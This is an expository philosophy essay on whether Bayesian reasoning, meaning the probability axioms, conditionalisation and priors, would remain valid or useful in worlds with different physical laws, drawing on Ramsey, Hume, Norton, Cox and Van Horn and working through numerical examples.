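# Whether Bayesian Reasoning Would Hold in Worlds with Different Physical Laws

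## Bayesian reasoning and the ways in which laws could differ

Bayesian reasoning represents beliefs as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Scientists use it to weigh theories, statisticians use it to estimate quantities, and many philosophers regard it as the best account of how evidence should change beliefs. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman. His friend Richard Price sent Bayes's *An Essay towards solving a problem in the Doctrine of Chances* to the Royal Society in 1763, after Bayes had died. In it, Bayes considered an event about which we know only how often it has happened and how often it has failed, and asked how likely its probability is to lie between any two limits. Price wrote in his covering letter that the answer shows what reason there is to think that an observed order comes from "stable causes or regulations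 in nature" and not from luck.

Price's remark ties the method to laws of nature. The rules of Bayesian reasoning look like mathematics, which should be the same under any physical laws, yet everyone who has used them has lived in a world with dependable regularities. Their success may be due partly to the rules and partly to the world. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would happen to the rules if the laws were different.

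### Credences and a worked update

A credence is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The set of possibilities to which a reasoner can assign credence is the reasoner's hypothesis space. Its members exclude one another, and together they cover every case under consideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives three axioms that credences ought to satisfy:

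1. No credence is less than 0.
2. The credence that some possibility or other in the space is true is 1.
3. When two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each.

Credences that satisfy all three axioms are coherent. Credences of 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain are incoherent because they add up to 1.05 instead of 1. Philosophers have defended the axioms by arguing that incoherent credences lead to sure losses in betting or to needless inaccuracy.

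The conditional probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is the share of E's probability in which H is also true: P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is not zero. Bayes' theorem follows in one step of algebra:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, the credence in H before the evidence E. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of E if H is true. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior.

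The theorem relates credences to one another at a single time but doesn't specify how they should change. That requires a further rule, conditionalisation. After a reasoner learns E and nothing else, their new credence in H should equal their old credence in H given E. To apply the rule, the reasoner sets the credence of every possibility that conflicts with E to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. This preserves their ratios, so if one remaining possibility was twice as credible as another, it still is.

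Suppose a reasoner is about to release some stones in mid-air and considers two hypotheses. On H1, stones always fall. On H2, each stone falls with chance 1/2, independently of the others. A chance here is a probability that a world's laws fix, regardless of what anyone believes. The reasoner starts with a credence of 1/2 in each hypothesis, and three stones fall. The likelihood of three falls is 1 on H1 and 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 on H2. The overall probability of the evidence is (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/8) = 9/16, so the posterior for H1 is 1/2 divided by 9/16, which is 8/9. Updating after each stone gives the same result, with credences of 2/3 and 4/5 in H1 after the first and second stones. The credence that a fourth stone will fall is now 17/18, up from 3/4 at the start. If any stone failed to fall, the credence in H1 would become zero and stay there, because updating multiplies the previous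 credence and any multiple of zero is zero.

This arithmetic does not involve gravity. Assumptions about the physical world entered at the start, in the choice of hypotheses and their credences.

### Four questions in one

To ask whether Bayesian reasoning would "remain meaningful" under other laws is to ask at least four things:

- Can anyone state the rules for that world, with a set of possibilities and numbers attached to them?
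- Do the rules bind a rational agent there, so that breaking them would be a mistake?
- Do they lead an agent there to true beliefs?
- Can anything in that world carry them out?

Even if the rules of Bayesian reasoning bind an agent, they may not lead it to the truth. This distinction goes back to Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who in 1926 gave one of the first defences of probabilities as degrees of belief. *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem* (de Canson, 2025) recounts how Ramsey separated a logic of consistency, which keeps beliefs from contradicting one another, from a logic of truth, which is supposed to bring them into line with the facts. He placed the probability axioms in the logic of consistency. Someone with a credence of 0.99 that the next dropped stone will rise and 0.01 that it will not is therefore coherent, even though those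 credences are badly wrong on Earth.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three ways in which the Bayesian rules are too demanding for human beings even in the actual world: credences must be exact real numbers, they must fit together without error, and every logical truth must receive credence 1, however hard it is to prove. If "ought" implies "can", nobody is obliged to follow rules that nobody can follow. Bayesians usually reply that an ideal can be worth approaching even for those who will never reach it. The practical question for a world with different laws is therefore whether anything there could come close to following the rules.

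### Seven kinds of world

We need to define "different laws" before we can test whether a rule holds under them. Chen (2023), in *Laws of Physics*, takes a possible world to be a spacetime with some distribution of matter in it, and takes a theory's laws to determine which worlds are compatible with the theory. Newton's theory of gravitation has two equations, one for how forces change motion and one for how masses attract, and any set of particle paths that satisfies both is a Newtonian world. Gyenis (2025), in *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility*, states the same idea in a form that suits the present question: a world is physically possible according to a theory if it is consistent with that theory's laws. Physicists routinely ask what would be possible if a theory were true, whether or not they believe it.

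The worlds that might cause trouble for Bayesian reasoning fall into seven kinds.

| Kind of world | Example | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Different constants, stable laws | Gravity is twice as strong, everywhere and always | Only the numbers that a reasoner ends up with |
| Laws that change with time | Stones fall until noon tomorrow and rise from then on | Whether past cases are a guide to later ones |
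| No patterns, or patterns that punish induction | Each stone does the opposite of what the record so far suggests | Whether learning improves prediction |
| Possibilities without chances | A ball may start to roll at any moment, and no moment has a probability | What a credence should try to match |
| Events that break classical logic | "A, and either B or C" is true, while "A and B" and "A and C" both fail | The addition rule, and the idea of a hypothesis space |
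| Uncomputable laws | The next event depends on a problem that no computer program can solve | Whether a reasoner can even represent the true hypothesis |
| No stable reasoners | Nothing lasts long enough to keep a record | Whether anything can carry out the rules |

Some of these are closer to familiar physics than they look. Gyenis discusses an example by the philosopher of science John Norton in which a ball rests on top of a specially shaped dome. Newton's equation has more than one solution here, so the ball can stay put or start rolling at an arbitrary moment. Neither the dome's shape nor the ball's initial state determines that moment, so the motion seems to begin without a cause. The laws of most physical theories also allow a completely empty world, with no reasoners in it.

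### Why different constants are harmless

People who imagine different physical laws often start by changing the constants, for example by making gravity stronger or the electron heavier. Such changes pose no problem for Bayesian reasoning, because a different value for a constant is another hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of the chance that a carbon-14 atom decays within 20 years. That chance could be any number from 0 to 1, and a reasoner can spread credence over all of these values, as they can for the strength of gravity. Ignoring air resistance, a stone dropped from 20 metres takes about 2.0 seconds to reach the ground on Earth, and would take about 1.4 seconds if gravity were twice as strong. A reasoner who timed such falls and had not ruled out any value in advance would settle on the local strength of gravity by the same procedure in either world.

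A reasoner can use the same formula, due to Pierre-Simon Laplace, in worlds where atoms decay at different rates. If a kind of atom has a fixed, unknown chance of decaying within a day, and the reasoner starts with credence spread evenly over all values of that chance, then after n decays in N independent trials, the credence that the next atom will decay is (n + 1) / (N + 2). This is 91/102, or about 0.89, in a world where 90 atoms out of 100 decay, and about 0.11 in a world where 10 out of 100 decay.

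There are two qualifications. The reasoner must start by giving the local value some credence, since someone certain that gravity has its earthly strength could never learn otherwise. Some values might also leave a world without chemistry, or without anything able to take measurements, and the problem would then be the lack of reasoners rather than the constant itself.

### Laws that change, and Hume's problem

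Laplace's formula also assumes that the chance stays the same from one trial to the next. Chen gives a law that violates this assumption. Force equals mass times acceleration up to a certain time t, and after t it equals acceleration multiplied by (8m⁹ − m⁵/7 + πm³ + km² + m), where m is the mass. No measurement made before t could distinguish this law from Newton's.

Adding a third hypothesis to the stone example shows how such a law affects an update. On this hypothesis, H3, the first three stones fall and all later ones rise. If each hypothesis has a prior of 1/3, then after three falls the credences are 8/17 in H1, 1/17 in H2 and 8/17 in H3. The evidence has greatly reduced the credence in H2, but it cannot separate H1 from H3, because both made three falls certain. Although the reasoner has followed every rule, the credence that the fourth stone will fall is exactly 1/2, the same as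 before the first stone dropped.

Hume raised an earlier form of this difficulty in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), where he asked what justifies induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. He argued that pure reasoning cannot justify it, because there is no contradiction in supposing that "the course of nature may change", and that experience cannot either, because every argument from experience already assumes that new cases will resemble old ones. Citing induction's past success as a reason to expect it to keep succeeding is itself an induction, which is what Hume called "going in a circle". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* illustrates this with an imaginary counter-inductive reasoner, who expects an outcome less the more often it has occurred. This person can argue, by counter-induction,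 that because counter-induction has mostly failed so far, it will do better from here on. Hume was not urging anyone to stop trusting experience. He wrote that he was quite satisfied with it as an agent, but as a philosopher wanted to know what it rested on.

Chen argues that assuming nature is uniform does not resolve Hume's difficulty, because the assumption is too vague. If it means that matter is the same everywhere, it is false, since the core of the Sun is nothing like the surface of the Earth. If it means that one law applies at all times, it rules nothing out, because the law that changes at t is also a single law, with a clause about t inside it. Chen proposes instead that induction needs laws to be reasonably simple. In Bayesian terms, that means giving H3 a lower prior than H1 before any stone has dropped, which the probability axioms do not require.

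Some Bayesians have thought that Hume's problem of induction requires no further answer from them. The philosopher Colin Howson argued in 2000 that conditionalisation is a rule of inference like those of deductive logic. Howson held that just as a deduction can be valid when its premises are false, a reasoner can move soundly from prior to posterior without any justification for the prior. If he was right, the rule could bind agents under any physical laws, including laws under which it misled them.

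De Canson argues that this separation fails. To conditionalise is to stay as close to one's old credences as the new evidence allows, and it is hard to see why anyone should stay close to credences they have no reason to hold. Defending the rule therefore requires defending the prior as well, which Howson hoped to avoid. The objection is a good one, but it applies only to the claim that whoever has a certain prior ought to adopt the matching posterior. A weaker version of conditionalisation requires only that the prior and posterior fit together, and an agent who came to distrust its prior could meet that requirement by giving the prior up. The objection also doesn't affect the three axioms, which concern how credences fit together at a single moment, wherever they came from.

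## Whether the rules of probability rest on physical facts

Ramsey placed the probability axioms in the logic of consistency. If he was right, no change in the laws of nature could affect them. Whether he was right depends on the arguments for obeying the axioms. One argument is that violating them exposes an agent to sure losses, and another is that it makes the agent's credences needlessly inaccurate. A third derives the axioms from elementary requirements of consistency. The premises of each argument may concern logic, the agent who holds the credences, or the physical world. Different physical laws most directly threaten arguments with premises of the last kind.

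### The Dutch book argument

The philosopher Alan Hájek defines a Dutch book as a set of bets at prices that guarantee a net loss. For example, someone with a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A would pay 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if A is true, and another 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if A is false. Exactly one of the bets pays, so they spend 1.20, get back 1, and lose 0.20 whether or not A is true. Someone with credences of 0.4 and 0.4 would sell both bets for a total of 0.80 and have to pay out 1, also losing 0.20.

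Someone whose credences break the addition rule can be made to lose money with three bets. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and a person has a credence of 0.3 in each but only 0.5 in "A or B". They buy bets on A and on B for 0.30 each and sell a bet on "A or B" for 0.50, where each bet pays 1 if it wins. They have spent 0.10 more than they received, and they lose that amount whatever happens, because they must pay out anything they win on A or B to the buyer of the "A or B" bet.

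Ramsey mentioned this danger only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. The full argument has five premises, of which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) gives exact statements of the two about prices:

1. Someone with credence p in A ought to pay p × S for a bet that returns S if A is true and nothing if A is false. This concerns the agent, who must also be willing to sell the bet at the same price.
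2. Someone who ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another ought to pay X + Y for the two together. This "package principle" also concerns the agent.
3. Exactly one of A and not-A is true. This concerns logic.
4. The truth about A comes to light and the bets pay out. This concerns the physical world.
5. Nobody ought to have credences that commit them to a sure loss. This concerns the agent.

The rest of the argument is mathematics. One theorem shows that a Dutch book exists against every incoherent set of credences, and its converse shows that none exists against a coherent set.

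Most objections are to the premises about prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who hates the anxiety of gambling may rightly turn down a bet on a proposition they are sure of. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz adds cases in which buying a bet on A would make A false or in which bets interfere with one another. For example, someone who has bet a large sum that they will buy no more bets today will not pay the usual price for another bet.

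Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, objects that an agent can refuse to bet. He imagines evidence so uninformative that it supports each of three exclusive outcomes exactly as much as that outcome's denial. Even-money bets on all three would then look fair, but one would win and two would lose, leaving a net loss of one stake. Norton concludes that a person in this position should decline the bets and keep the beliefs. The statistician Peter Walley described more cautious bettors, who have a maximum price for buying a bet and a higher minimum price for selling it. Someone who buys a bet on A for at most 0.30 and sells it for at least 0.70 is safe from Dutch books but has no single credence in A.

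Norton also borrows a joke of Hájek's: a kind bookmaker could use the same incoherent prices to give the agent a sure gain, by buying both bets at 0.60 each and so paying 1.20 for a return of 1. This weakens the argument less than it seems to, because someone with coherent credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would also gladly sell at 0.60 and make the same gain. The argument establishes that an agent who puts one price on each bet and trades freely at it should keep those prices coherent. Norton accepts this for insurers and futures traders, but denies that everyone with beliefs is in their position.

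### The argument from accuracy

In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce published an argument that does not involve money. He treats a credence as an estimate of a proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. The simplest version of the argument measures error with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised in 1950 to grade weather forecasts. The score is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the corresponding truth value, so lower scores are better.

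Credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A have a total squared error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether A is true or false. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total squared error of 0.50 in either case, so they are more accurate whatever the truth is. In general, when credences in the possibilities add up to more than 1, subtracting an equal share of the excess from each makes them more accurate, provided that none drops below zero. For example, credences of 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain become 0.725 and 0.275, which lowers the total squared error by 0.00125 whether or not it rains.

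The argument assumes, as a matter of logic, that one of A and not-A has truth value 1 and the other has 0. It also assumes that an agent's credences should aim at accuracy, and that no agent should keep credences when some alternative is more accurate in every case. It requires a fact about whether A is true, but nobody has to bet on A or learn the answer, so it depends less on the world than the Dutch book argument does.

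The argument's weak point is its choice of squared distances. Norton tries other exponents and finds that, with three or more outcomes, none of them favours coherent credences, not even 1.99 or 2.01. For example, when three outcomes get equal credence, cubing the distances makes the best credence in each about 0.41, so the three sum to 1.24. With an exponent of 1.5, the best credence in each is 0.2, so they sum to 0.6. With only two outcomes, any exponent above 1 still favours credences that sum to 1.

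Joyce at first defended the squared measure with a list of conditions, but later conceded that they were "not all well justified". In 2009 he proposed a weaker condition, that no acceptable measure may rank a coherent set of credences below some incoherent set in every case. Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew, who themselves defend accuracy arguments, objected in 2010 that this privileges probability functions from the start. One argument for this privilege is that evidence could show that three outcomes have chances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A measure on which credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 always did worse than some incoherent set would rule out matching credences to those chances before any evidence came in. This argument requires only that such chances are possible, so it does not depend on which laws hold. But its premises do include probabilities, as Norton alleges.

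### Cox and Jaynes on consistency

The physicist Richard Cox took another approach in 1946, and Edwin Jaynes, also a physicist, later based a philosophy of statistics on it. They started with a number for how strongly one proposition supports another and asked which rules such numbers must obey. Jaynes imagined designing a robot that reasons sensibly.

| Requirement | What it concerns |
|---|---|
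| One real number expresses the support for a proposition | The agent |
| Logically equivalent propositions have equal support | Logic |
| The support for A determines the support for not-A | Logic, and how the agent weighs evidence |
| The support for "A and B" depends only on the support for A, and for B given A | How the agent weighs evidence |
| Small changes in support have small effects | The agent |

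To derive the product rule, let F be the unknown rule for combining support. For propositions A, B and C, let z be the support for A, y the support for B given A, and x the support for C given both. Combining A with B and then adding C gives F(x, F(y, z)). Combining B with C, given A, and then adding A gives F(F(x, y), z). Both express the support for "A and B and C", so they must be equal. Cox proved that every sufficiently smooth rule with this property is multiplication, once the numbers are put on a suitable scale. The credence in "A and B" therefore equals the credence in A times the credence in B given A, which is the product rule. Similar reasoning about denials gives the sum rule, by which the credences in A and not-A add up to 1.

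Halpern (2011) showed in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* that the proof has a gap. The two groupings must agree only for values of x, y and z that the agent's beliefs actually take, and a finite set of possibilities gives only finitely many such values. Halpern constructed beliefs about 12 possibilities that follow ordinary probabilities, except for a tiny shift δ between two of the possibilities whenever the agent's information leaves three particular ones open. These beliefs satisfy Cox's requirements, with smooth rules for "and" and "not". Yet at one point the two groupings would have to yield (3 − δ)/19 and 3/19, and no change of scale can turn the beliefs into probabilities. The sum rule still holds in this example, but the conditional credences don't fit together as probabilities must.

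Several repairs exist. The mathematician Jeff Paris added a condition that the agent's degrees of belief come arbitrarily close to every number from 0 to 1, which requires infinitely many possibilities. In *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, Terenin and Draper (2015) object that such a proof does not cover the roll of two dice. They instead require that the rules still work when the agent imagines the same event happening again. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern discusses adding irrelevant events, such as tosses of a fair coin, until there are enough values. He regards all the repairs he lists as rather strong assumptions. None of the repairs requires a world to contain dice or coins, since the agent only has to be able to think about them. But they do exclude agents with finitely many degrees of confidence, and every agent made of matter may have this limit.

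Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, avoids most of these difficulties because he does not assume that support is a number or that any two degrees of support can be compared. He requires four things: logically equivalent statements are equally plausible; defining a new term does not change plausibility; adding irrelevant information does not change it either; and if A implies B but B does not imply A, then A is strictly less plausible than B. From these he proves that plausibility must behave like the fraction of cases satisfying the premise in which the conclusion is also true.

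The result implies that, without background information, past experience never influences expectations. Three dropped stones can each fall or not fall, which makes eight cases. Two of the eight begin with two falls, and the third stone falls in one of those, so the credence in a third fall is 1/2. It would still be 1/2 after a thousand falls. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had considered this way of counting and rejected it because it ruled out learning from experience. Van Horn replies that background information belongs in the premise. If the premise includes the assumption that all the stones share one unknown tendency to fall, and gives equal weight to every strength of that tendency, the same counting gives very nearly Laplace's formula, and the credence in a third fall after two is about 3/4. The logic of plausibility is then the same in every world, but learning from experience depends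 on a premise that the logic does not supply.

### Arguments for conditionalisation

The arguments so far concern credences at a single moment. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* recounts Ian Hacking's 1967 observation that the ordinary Dutch book argument does not extend to updating. If someone's credences are coherent after they learn something, bets based only on the new credences cannot guarantee a loss, however those credences changed.

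David Lewis and Paul Teller found a way round this with bets placed at different times. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.5 that the barometer will drop by noon, and 0.6 that it will rain tonight given that it drops. If it does drop, they plan to adopt a credence of 0.5 in rain instead of 0.6. A bookmaker who knows the plan sells them three bets in the morning:

- 0.30 for a bet that returns 1 if the barometer drops and it rains
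- 0.30 for a bet that returns 0.60 if the barometer does not drop
- 0.05 for a bet that returns 0.10 if the barometer drops

The person pays 0.65 in total. If the barometer stays up, they collect 0.60. If it drops, they collect 0.10 and sell the bet on rain back to the bookmaker for 0.50, the price they now put on it. Either way they end up with 0.60 and lose 0.05. A similar example in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott, 2008) ends in a sure loss of two cents.

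A second argument uses expected accuracy. If the barometer drops, the person must choose a credence in rain. Judged by the morning's credences, credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain have an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48, where lower is better. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have an expected score of 0.50, and every other choice also scores above 0.48. Conditionalisation is therefore the plan the person already expects to be most accurate.

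Both arguments need an agent who can list in advance what they might learn. J. Dmitri Gallow noted in a 2019 abstract on PhilArchive that the betting theorems require non-trivial assumptions about which evidence someone might acquire. In the standard version, the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another, and the agent recognises which one they have received. The bookmaker also has to know the agent's plan for revising their beliefs, so this method can't guarantee a loss for someone with no plan.

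These assumptions would fail in a world where events occurred that nobody had conceived of, or where memories changed between morning and noon. The agent would then have no suitable list or would misread it. Conditionalisation would still be the best plan for the evidence the agent had foreseen, but there would be no rule for evidence the agent had not foreseen. The accuracy argument also relies on the morning's credences to evaluate plans, but it gives no reason to think those credences were any good, which is again de Canson's complaint.

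### Premises that a strange world could break

All three arguments for coherence assume that exactly one of A and not-A is true. Terenin and Draper credit the philosopher Mark Colyvan with observing that Cox's theorem can fail without this assumption. If there were a third case in which neither was true and neither bet paid, someone with credences of 0.4 and 0.4 who sold both bets for 0.80 would keep the money in that case, so a loss would no longer be certain. The accuracy argument would change too, because in the third case the penalty is 0.32 for credences of 0.4 and 0.4 but still 0.50 for 0.5 and 0.5, so the coherent pair would not be more accurate in every case. Both arguments would still rule out credences that sum to more than 1. Their conclusions depend on the list of possible cases, and a different logic gives a different list. Different physical laws seldom change the list, because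 "the pointer is above 7" is either true or not under almost any laws. Quantum events are the main possible exception.

The Dutch book argument also requires that bets can be settled. A bet that all stones always fall can be lost on any day but never won, because no day is the last one to check. In a world that quickly destroyed its records, nobody could settle bets about the past either. These problems weaken the argument as practical advice, in our world as well as in others, but do not affect the accuracy argument.

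The accuracy argument has its own physical premise, that the truth of A does not depend on anyone's credence in A. Imagine a world where A is true whenever a certain person's credence in it is below 0.5, and false otherwise. No coherent pair of credences can score better than 0.50 there. If the person has a credence of 0.49 in A and 0 in not-A, which is incoherent, A is true and they get a better score of 0.51² + 0² = 0.26. The argument compares scores case by case, which makes sense only when changing one's credences doesn't also change which case is real. That condition holds for falling stones on Earth because of how stones work, but it could fail in another world. Even in the imagined world, the person has a reason to be coherent, since if they knew the law and their own credence of 0.49, they would have conclusive evidence for A. That evidence would support raising their credence in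 A, while the pursuit of accuracy would favor leaving it at 0.49.

The last assumption is that a single real number can express support. Jaynes thought this was practically forced on us, because his robot's brain had to work by a definite physical process. Norton answers that a computer can also represent quantities and relations that are not single numbers. He is right, and his answer holds under any laws that permit computers. John Maynard Keynes argued a century ago that some degrees of support cannot be compared. Whether support always takes the form of a number is therefore an open question even under our own physical laws.

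### Norton's charge of circularity

Norton thinks no repair could be good enough. In a valid deductive argument, the premises must be at least as strong as the conclusion. He holds that the claim "support must follow the probability axioms" is contingent, meaning it could be false without contradiction. Any proof of it must therefore have premises that already contain it in some form, and anyone who doubts the conclusion should also doubt the premises. On this view, a proof can make probabilities feel more natural but not safer to assume. Norton compares the search for better proofs to attempts to square the circle.

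Norton says this objection applies only to deductive proofs of contingent claims, not to every argument in philosophy. He compares the proofs of coherence to Anselm's attempt to prove by logic alone that God exists.

Norton applies the charge to the Dutch book by examining what makes a bet fair. Over a long series of similar bets, someone who always pays q for a return of 1 gains on average r − q per bet, where r is the frequency of wins. Buyers and sellers do equally well only if q equals r. Frequencies obey the probability axioms, so fair prices do too, and Norton concludes that the proof assumes what it set out to show. But "fair" has two meanings here. The Dutch book argument requires only that the agent be willing to take either side, as the person who assigns 0.6 to both A and not-A is. Norton's calculation requires the stronger condition that the two sides actually do equally well,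 which that person's prices don't meet. His calculation also suggests that the axioms are robust. In any finite record, the frequencies of A and not-A sum to 1 because each trial counts once, even if the frequencies never converge.

Van Horn's theorem also bears on the charge, because it derives numbers and comparability instead of assuming them. It also identifies the premise that Norton has to reject. When evidence is entirely uninformative, Norton gives "A" and "A or B" equal support, whereas Van Horn requires "A" to have strictly less because it rules out more. A reader can judge this premise without already favoring probability. Proofs can therefore turn a vague dispute about probability into a definite one about a single premise, a use that Norton undervalues.

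The best reply to Norton questions whether coherence is contingent in the sense he needs. He thinks it is contingent because any logic of induction must restrict what can happen by more than logical consistency does, but coherence alone adds no such restriction. Norton himself observes that the standard calculations with probabilities are deductive, and that induction enters only with a further rule to expect outcomes whose probability is close to 1. His objection therefore works against the claim that the axioms are a complete and universal logic of induction, but it is much weaker against Ramsey's claim that they keep a set of numerical credences consistent. Ramsey's claim has premises beyond logic, but only a few of them concern nature. The rest concern what agents value and how they represent support. An agent has good reason to be coherent under any physical laws if they have a single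 number for each proposition, exactly one outcome is true, and the outcome does not depend on their opinion.

### What coherence leaves open

Although the axioms are robust in this way, they do very little to determine what a reasoner should predict. After seeing a hundred black ravens, a coherent reasoner may raise, keep or lower their credence that the next raven will be black. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the outcome depends entirely on the prior. The computer scientist Ernest Davis gives an example in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* (2013), with one conclusion and six pieces of evidence that can be present or absent in 64 combinations. The axioms allow any 64 numbers between 0 and 1 as the credences in the conclusion given those combinations.

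Davis also describes a hypothetical experiment. People who do not know that all Roman Catholic priests are men look at photographs of priests, one after another, and say how likely it is that every priest is male. One sensible prior gives a credence of 0.1 to all priests being male and 0.1 to none being male, and spreads the other 0.8 evenly over the proportions in between. After 11 photographs of men, the credence that all 400,000 priests are male rises to 0.6. Another prior treats each priest as a separate toss of a fair coin. After the same 11 photographs, each of the remaining 399,989 priests is still as likely to be a woman as a man, and the credence that all of them are male is 1/2 to the power of 399,989.

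A prior that treats each person's sex as a coin toss is absurd for priests but about right for the babies born in Brazil last year. The prior that suits priests would be badly wrong for the babies. Both priors are coherent, so choosing between them requires some knowledge of priests and babies.

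## Why learning needs a prior that expects patterns

The difference between what priests and babies know is too tangled to write out in full. For an urn of coloured balls, the relevant knowledge can fit in one sentence about how the balls got there. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Inductive Bias* (2007), used such urns to show that two people can reach opposite conclusions from the same balls without either making a mistake.

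### Opposite lessons from one urn

Suppose someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white, without putting any back. A reasoner who knows that the urn started with 10 red and 10 white balls should have a credence of 7/11 that the next ball is red, because seven red and four white balls remain. A second reasoner believes that whoever filled the urn picked a number f between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and then gave each ball a chance f of being red. This reasoner's credence should be 4/11.

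For the second answer, the credence in red is the average of f, weighted by the probability of each value after the draws. For a given f, the chance of drawing these nine balls in the order they came is f³(1 − f)⁶. Because all values of f started out equally likely, this expression also gives their relative weights after the draws. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, an online explainer, gives the area under f^M(1 − f)^N between 0 and 1 as M!N!/(M + N + 1)!. The average is therefore 4!6!/11! divided by 3!6!/10!, which is 4/11.

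Bayes's own example solves the problem without the integral. Someone rolls a ball across a table to mark a place, then rolls nine more, counting each as red if it stops to the left of the marker. The ten balls divide the table into 11 gaps. If the person knows only the order in which the balls lie, the next ball is equally likely to stop in any of the gaps. If three balls lie to the left of the marker, four of the gaps do too, so the probability that the next ball is red is 4/11.

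Both reasoners started with a credence of 1/2 in red. After seeing more white balls than red, one now leans towards red and the other towards white. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a monkey fills the urn, and each ball it throws in has a 1/4 chance of being red, independently of the rest. After seeing three red balls in a row, a reasoner still has a credence of 1/4 that the fourth will be red.

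In a sequel, *Priors as Mathematical Objects*, Yudkowsky argues that the prior is really a table giving a probability to every possible sequence (1,024 of them for ten balls), rather than the opening figure of 1/2. Priors that agree about each single ball can disagree widely about sequences. The probability that the first five balls are all red is 1/252 for an urn with five balls of each colour, 1/32 for fair coin flips, and 1/6 for the reasoner with the unknown f. Conditionalisation only crosses out the rows of the table that conflict with the evidence, so the table already fixes what the reasoner will conclude from any record. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, finds something "a bit alien" in this, since a Bayesian has settled how to respond to every possible observation before making any.

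### The prior that never learns

Learning is impossible under the prior that seems fairest, which gives every sequence the same probability. Van Horn's theorem prescribes this prior for someone with no background information. Among sequences of 11 trials, only two begin with ten successes, and they differ only in the last trial. If they are equally probable, then after ten successes in ten trials the credence in another success is 1/2, as it was at the start. Laplace's rule gives 11/12. Neth credits the observation to George Boole, who published it in 1854, and the no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning extend it to learning algorithms in general.

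Schurz (2020) notes in *Meta-Induction* that conditionalisation can never wash this prior out, however much evidence comes in, and explains this by what the prior implies about frequencies. Sequences with roughly equal numbers of successes and failures vastly outnumber the others. About 96% of all sequences of 100 trials contain between 40 and 60 successes, and the concentration around one half gets tighter as sequences get longer. Someone who treats all sequences alike is therefore nearly certain, before any trial, that about half of a long run will be successes. Schurz calls this "maximally dogmatic". This prior is even over sequences but extremely uneven over frequencies, while Laplace's is even over frequencies but extremely uneven over sequences, so there is no special reason to call either one neutral.

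### How little trust in induction is enough

A reasoner who gives most of their credence to the equal-sequences prior can still learn from experience if they give a little to a model that expects patterns. Suppose they give a credence of one in a million to Laplace's model of an unknown fixed chance, and the rest to fair coin flips. Laplace's model gives n successes in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1), while coin flips give them 1/2ⁿ. For thirty successes, that is 1/31 under Laplace's model and about 1 in 1.07 billion under coin flips. The evidence therefore favours Laplace's model by a factor of about 35 million, and multiplying by the prior odds of one to a million gives odds of about 35 to 1 in its favour.

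| Successes in a row | Odds on Laplace's model | Credence in another success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 1 to 10,700 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 1 to 20 | 0.522 |
| 25 | 1.3 to 1 | 0.761 |
| 30 | 35 to 1 | 0.956 |
| 40 | 27,000 to 1 | 0.976 |

For twenty trials this person behaves almost exactly like someone who cannot learn, and ten trials later they are confident. A credence of one in a billion would delay the change by only about ten successes, because each success nearly doubles the odds. Weaker patterns take much longer to shift the odds. For example, sixty successes in 100 trials would leave them about unchanged.

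So an agent in an orderly world needs very little initial confidence that the world is orderly to overcome the hypothesis that it is random. Laplace's model gains so quickly because this rival spreads credence over a billion sequences of thirty trials. The same small trust in induction would not so easily overcome a rival that predicts another pattern. For example, a rival on which thirty successes come first and failures follow would make the evidence certain, as H3 did with the stones, so none of the thirty successes would count against it.

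### Whether anyone could be consistently counter-inductive

Swapping the colours in Laplace's formula is the obvious way to make counter-induction exact. After R red and W white balls, the credence that the next ball is red becomes (W + 1)/(R + W + 2), which is 1/12 after ten red balls and no white ones.

The axioms permit this. *Priors as Mathematical Objects* explains how to turn any rule for predicting the next ball into a table of probabilities for whole sequences, by multiplying the rule's credences in each ball given the ones before it. A reader's program in the comments does this for the swapped formula, under which two red balls have a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The credences in red and white add up to 1 at every step, so the probabilities of all sequences of a given length also add up to 1. Bets based on this table would not guarantee a loss.

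The counter-inductive prior predicts poorly in a world like ours. It gives ten red balls in a row a probability of about 1 in 40 million, while Laplace's prior gives 1/11. Even a reasoner with only a slight doubt about counter-induction would therefore soon come to favour Laplace's prior. Someone who starts out 99.99% confident in the counter-inductive prior and gives the remaining 0.01% to Laplace's would, after ten red balls, favour Laplace's by about 363 to 1.

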